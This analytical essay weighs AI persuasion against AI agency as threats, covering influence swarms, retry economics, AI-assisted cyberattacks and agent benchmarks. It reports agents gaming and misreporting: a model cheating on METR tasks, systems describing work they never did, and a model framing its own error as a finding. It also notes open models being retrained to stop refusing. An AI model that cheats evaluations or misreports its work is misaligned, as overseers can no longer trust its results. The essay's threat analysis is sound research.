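A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt in real time to people's responses, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas. The agents would map social networks to find receptive communities, post at irregular times to avoid looking like bots, and test which messages work.

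A swarm of AI agents would supply most of what an influence operation needs besides persuasive text. It could also persuade people without any single comment having to win an argument. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a thousand ordinary voices that appear independent could create a false impression of agreement. Without persuading anybody, it could also drive a journalist or politician out of public life through constant abuse.

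Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and some of the steps look harder than they suggest. They imagine swarms running millions of small tests and copying the winning messages. But distinguishing a 1.2% response rate from a 1% rate takes about 43,000 views of each message. Almost nobody saw the Iranian comments, so a swarm would have learned nothing from them. Such tests also select for messages that get a reaction, which may not be the ones that change minds. And UNICEF won't confirm a partnership that doesn't exist, however well the swarm is coordinated.

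Lasting personas could help investigators. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concluded that small models could already produce propaganda automatically. The personas kept a very stable style, which would help them sustain an operation but might also make them easier to detect. If thousands of personas share a model, learning how one writes could help investigators find the others.

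The evidence that swarms work comes mainly from simulations. *IO Factory* (2026) models a whole campaign in which operators act through public accounts on an audience of simulated civilians. Such a simulation can show how agents with memory, tools and accounts might keep a campaign going, but not whether real people would believe them. In many real campaigns, people still select, edit and post what the AI generates, according to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026).

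AI is starting to help with planning as well as writing. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on a wider effort that OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". In both cases, a state organisation already had the staff to carry out the plans.

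If swarms become effective, it will be because agents have become reliable enough to run accounts and coordinate for months. The danger would then come from agency and persuasion together, which supports the objection that persuasion alone isn't enough. But that objection is much weaker against anyone who already has the other inputs. A political party can text voters under its own name, and a government that controls the national news doesn't need fake accounts to reach people.

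### The operations nobody caught

All of these cases come from operations that somebody exposed, and clumsy operations are easier to expose. Suppose 20 out of 100 operations are effective. If investigators catch half of the 80 ineffective ones but only a tenth of the effective ones, they will publish 40 failures and 2 successes. Anyone reading their reports would conclude that about 5% of operations work, when 20% do.

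Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University similarly warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that people shouldn't "over-index" on OpenAI's first report. OpenAI also mainly sees operators who use its own products. A careful operator could run an open model on private computers, where no AI company would see the prompts. Musser expected cost to lead large campaigns to do this anyway.

The Zurich experiment shows that a competent operation can go unnoticed. Its comments stayed up for months on a closely moderated forum, and the moderators found out only because the researchers told them.

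Something similar happened on a larger scale in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In September 2026 Anthropic exposed a network of about 70 AI-powered fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 318 articles on subjects such as the war in the country's east. Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, told Global Voices (*Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed*, 2026) that his team hadn't recognised the network's full extent. Congolese journalists often lack reliable electricity and internet access, and can't afford many of the tools for analysing such campaigns.

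An operation can also go unnoticed because nobody reads what it publishes, and 318 articles across 70 sites average fewer than five per site. Success sometimes makes exposure more likely, as when Dark Clark's false claims drew fact-checks and official denials. The bias is therefore probably smaller for operations that need a large public audience than for those aimed at a few officials or a single online community, whose success might leave no public trace.

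## Does ordinary agency also become dangerous when it is cheap?

Ordinary persuasion is worrying because it is cheap, and the same reasoning seems to apply to action. If a million AIs that persuade as well as an average person are dangerous because they cost almost nothing, a million AIs that work as well as an average person should be dangerous at the same price, and there would be no contrast between persuasion and agency.

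A million agents may be an underestimate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, about one for every four people alive. This is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models.

One can defend the contrast between persuasion and agency by arguing that the world already has plenty of average people, that agents need supervision, and that errors multiply over the steps of a task. These points hold for a task like booking a holiday, but they are less true of some of the tasks a criminal might want done.

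### Most people won't do the harmful jobs

Suppose a criminal wants someone to try common passwords on the email accounts of small businesses. The work takes patience, but most adults could learn it in an afternoon. Most would also refuse to do it, and those who agreed would want to be paid for the risk of prison and might talk to the police. The gangs behind romance-baiting scams got around this shortage of willing workers by trafficking people and forcing them to work.

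An AI model running on a criminal's own computer needs no wage and won't go to the police. AI companies train their models to refuse criminal work, so criminals still face some shortage of labour, but people can retrain an open model to stop refusing. The premise that average labour is plentiful is therefore right about legal work, but it has never been true of much harmful work.

The need for supervision also varies with the task. A person has to approve each payment an agent makes if a wrong one would empty the account. But nobody has to watch an agent guessing passwords, because the login page shows whether each guess was right.

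### When trying again works

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only about 8% of 50-step tasks. But its owner can run it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.08 and ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. Twenty attempts raise it to 81%, and fifty to 98%. Making ten attempts therefore helps as much as raising the reliability of each step from 95% to almost 99%.

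Repeated attempts make up for a low success rate only if the attempts are independent. An agent with an average success rate of 8% might have an 8% chance at every task, or it might always succeed at 8% of tasks and always fail at the rest. Given ten attempts at each task, the first agent would succeed at least once on about 57% of tasks, while the second would still succeed on only 8%.

Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. Mercor (2026), a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, ran models four times on each of a set of professional tasks. Models solved a substantial share of the tasks in some runs but not others. On some tasks, a model made sense of a confusing set of messages in one run but didn't look for the numbers it needed in another. Retries would help with such failures.

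They would probably help less in GDPx, a test of long specialist tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law.

GDPx also shows that attempts aren't free. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12% of tasks at $51.41 each, or about $428 per success. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 10.9% at $16.29 each, or about $149 per success. That is cheap for specialist work with an eight-hour time limit, but it is about 3,000 times the cost of generating a chatbot's side of a conversation. It also excludes the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

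### When trying again doesn't work

Finding the successful attempt can be the hardest part. Suppose an agent succeeds 8% of the time, and an automated checker accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. Out of 1,000 attempts, 80 are good and 920 are bad. The checker accepts 72 of the good ones and 184 of the bad ones, so only about 28% of the accepted work is good.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

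Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, with up to five restarts per problem. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the specialists behind the problems, and about 114 failed an integrity check. In most of those failures, the system described work it hadn't done. Running such a system ten times could produce ten papers that all report success.

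The counts are approximate. The judge was another copy of GPT-6 Astra, one of the systems tested, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

Retries also fail when a mistake is costly. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance *a* of setting off an alarm that ends the whole effort. Every attempt then leads to success, to the alarm, or to nothing, in which case the agent tries again. If it can keep trying for ever:

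> chance of succeeding before the alarm = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

| Chance that a failure sets off the alarm | Chance of succeeding first, if *p* = 8% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 8% |

A weak agent with unlimited attempts is a serious threat if its target notices one failed attempt in a hundred, but a minor one if the target notices half of them.

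### Whether the results add up

All this suggests that it is better to divide tasks by whether their results add up and whether they tolerate errors than by whether they involve persuasion or agency. A task's results add up if a thousand copies of a system achieve roughly a thousand times as much as one. A task tolerates errors if a failed attempt does the system's owner little harm and doesn't spoil the other attempts. Cheap, average ability becomes powerful when both are true, whether the system is talking or acting.

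| Task | Usual label | Do results add up across copies? | Does it tolerate errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting voters before a close election | Persuasion | Yes, each extra vote counts | Yes, most people just stop replying |
| Talking one general into disobeying an order | Persuasion | No, there is only one general | No, the general may report it |
| Trying weak passwords on a million systems | Agency | Yes, each break-in adds to the harm | Yes, a wrong guess costs almost nothing |
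| Reading a million people's stolen messages for secrets | Agency | Yes, each secret is worth something | Yes, missing one costs nothing |
| Laundering the proceeds of fraud | Agency | Yes, each transfer moves more money | No, one odd transfer can get an account frozen |
| Finding a new kind of flaw in a web browser | Agency | No, a thousand amateurs don't add up to an expert | Yes, failures on the attacker's own computer alert nobody |

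Three of the six tasks pass both tests, and two of those three involve agency. Carlini's examples of phishing and surveillance pass for the same reason. The case of the general involves persuasion, but a million average talkers would be no use there.

The browser flaw differs from the others because one success is enough. Retries could make up for a small chance of success, but an untrained adult's chance is roughly zero, so retrying wouldn't help.

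The original contrast still has some basis. Errors are usually tolerable when talking to strangers, whereas much of the work people want agents to do involves payments, contracts or deletions that are hard to undo. Persuasion is therefore more likely than agency to pass the second test, though there are important exceptions.

Defenders can also change how a task scores by making errors more damaging to the attacker. For example, a login page can lock an account after five wrong guesses, and a bank can freeze an account at the first suspicious transfer.

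### Old weaknesses, found in minutes

Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 are the best real-world test of cheap, unoriginal agency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) describes how attackers took agent software that security firms use to test their own defences and ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models. Some of the attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline. The attackers used common tools and exploited no new vulnerabilities, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheap.

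The agents' work is routine. They look for systems that anyone can reach from the internet, try lists of weak passwords, and misuse interfaces meant for software developers, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Within minutes, they can now find weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. Some of the tools are free to download.

An average adult couldn't set up this software, so it isn't quite lay-level agency. But human attackers could always have done the same things, and mostly didn't because so many of the targets weren't worth an evening's work. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, similarly says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that AI lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable", but hasn't created new ways to attack.

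Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October, about eight times as many per day. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, though the article doesn't give a number.

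However, one attack can lead to many reports. If attackers break into a cloud provider, every company that stores data there may have to file its own. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026), on the same website, gives a separate count by the MM Research Institute, a market research firm. The institute found 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September, up 49% from a year earlier, and another 31 by 13 October. That is an increase from about 1.7 a day to 2.4. Companies may take longer to announce a leak than to report it to the commission, but for now the second count shows an increase of about 40% rather than 700%.

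The breakdown by firm size is more informative than the total. MM Research found that leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled, while leaks at firms with more than 1,000 rose by 33%. Cheap agents should produce this pattern. Suppose breaking into a small firm earns an attacker $200 but takes a day of a skilled hacker's time, which costs $500. The attack loses money until an agent can do it for $20. But the figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and small firms may have been falling behind on security anyway.

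However, an Epoch AI analysis that Stewart links to, published by early October, found that cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Either the effect of AI is very recent (the rise that the NCSC describes began only in September), or it is still too small to show up everywhere.

These agents are in one way easier to stop than persuaders, because all the copies look for the same neglected weaknesses. A firm that replaces a weak password stops every copy that relied on it, and the NCSC says that basic security measures still work against AI. No defense works as well against a persuasive chatbot, since even the best warning only halved its effect.

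Defenders can run cheap agents too. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a pilot in which AI found hundreds of potential problems in the UK government's code. But defenders then have to fix each one without breaking the system, which is slow work with little room for error, while attackers only have to find the problems that nobody has fixed yet.

### Computers used to defeat the agents

The idea that AI talks better than it acts was most convincing in 2023 and 2024, because agents could barely use a computer then. Zhou and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a forum. Their best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. Xie and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks that use ordinary desktop programs. The best model completed 12% of them, while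 people completed 72%.

The people in both studies were computer science students, so the gap between models and the average adult was probably smaller. It was still far larger than any gap in the persuasion experiments of the time, where models and people were about equally persuasive. A model that persuaded as well as a person succeeded at using a website less than a fifth as often as a student did.

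These results support Barnes's guess that persuasion might arrive before agency. They don't show that agency at the level of an ordinary person is harmless, because the agents of 2024 were far below that level, even though AI could already persuade about as well as an ordinary person. Those agents were harmless mainly because they didn't work.

### Do any leading agents still act like an average person?

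Computer-use scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the test, taking about 40 minutes per task. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. These scores shouldn't be compared with the students' 72%, because the tests have changed and neither figure comes with a new human baseline.

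The research group METR measures agents by how long a skilled person would need to do the software and research tasks that the agents can complete with a 50% success rate. Its tests are becoming too easy. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

By June the results had become almost impossible to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* estimates that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these numbers robust, but even the lowest is more than a full working day for a skilled person, which is well beyond what an average adult could do in software at any length.

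Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real work. The length of the tasks that agents could do inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's results implied. This is a good reason to distrust the 270 hours, but not to put the agents back at lay level, because the work is research and engineering that most adults can't do at all.

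Tests of paid work show the same mixture of high skill and frequent failure. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard in 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 has since met it in 15.8%. An adult with no training in architecture or animation would presumably score close to zero.

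In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In the November round, Hong scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

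An employer can't use work that scores 82% as it stands. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and that somebody has to find and fix each mistake. This changes quickly once a model reaches the standard. The researchers dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

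Some of the mistakes are strange for such a capable system. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A careful human assistant without a degree might have asked why the answers were missing.

The models are also inconsistent. Mercor found that even GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model it tested, solved only 56.3% of the tasks on all four runs. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and financial reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were equally hard, it would have answered about 91% correctly on any one attempt.

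So "lay level" no longer describes any leading agent. The best ones know and can do far more at a computer than an average adult, but on some simple points they need more checking than an ordinary employee. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that are becoming harder to describe. When he told it to start a business, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to find planned projects. Someone could use an agent to search a million strangers' messages in the same way.

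A small, cheap model may still perform at about lay level on average, and the premise about plentiful labour might apply to it. But some cheap models can now exceed that level. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test of GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. The model used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users. Each attack cost about $1,000, roughly what a campaign would pay to win 14 supporters through unpaid chats on Meta, even if the chatbot kept its full effect.
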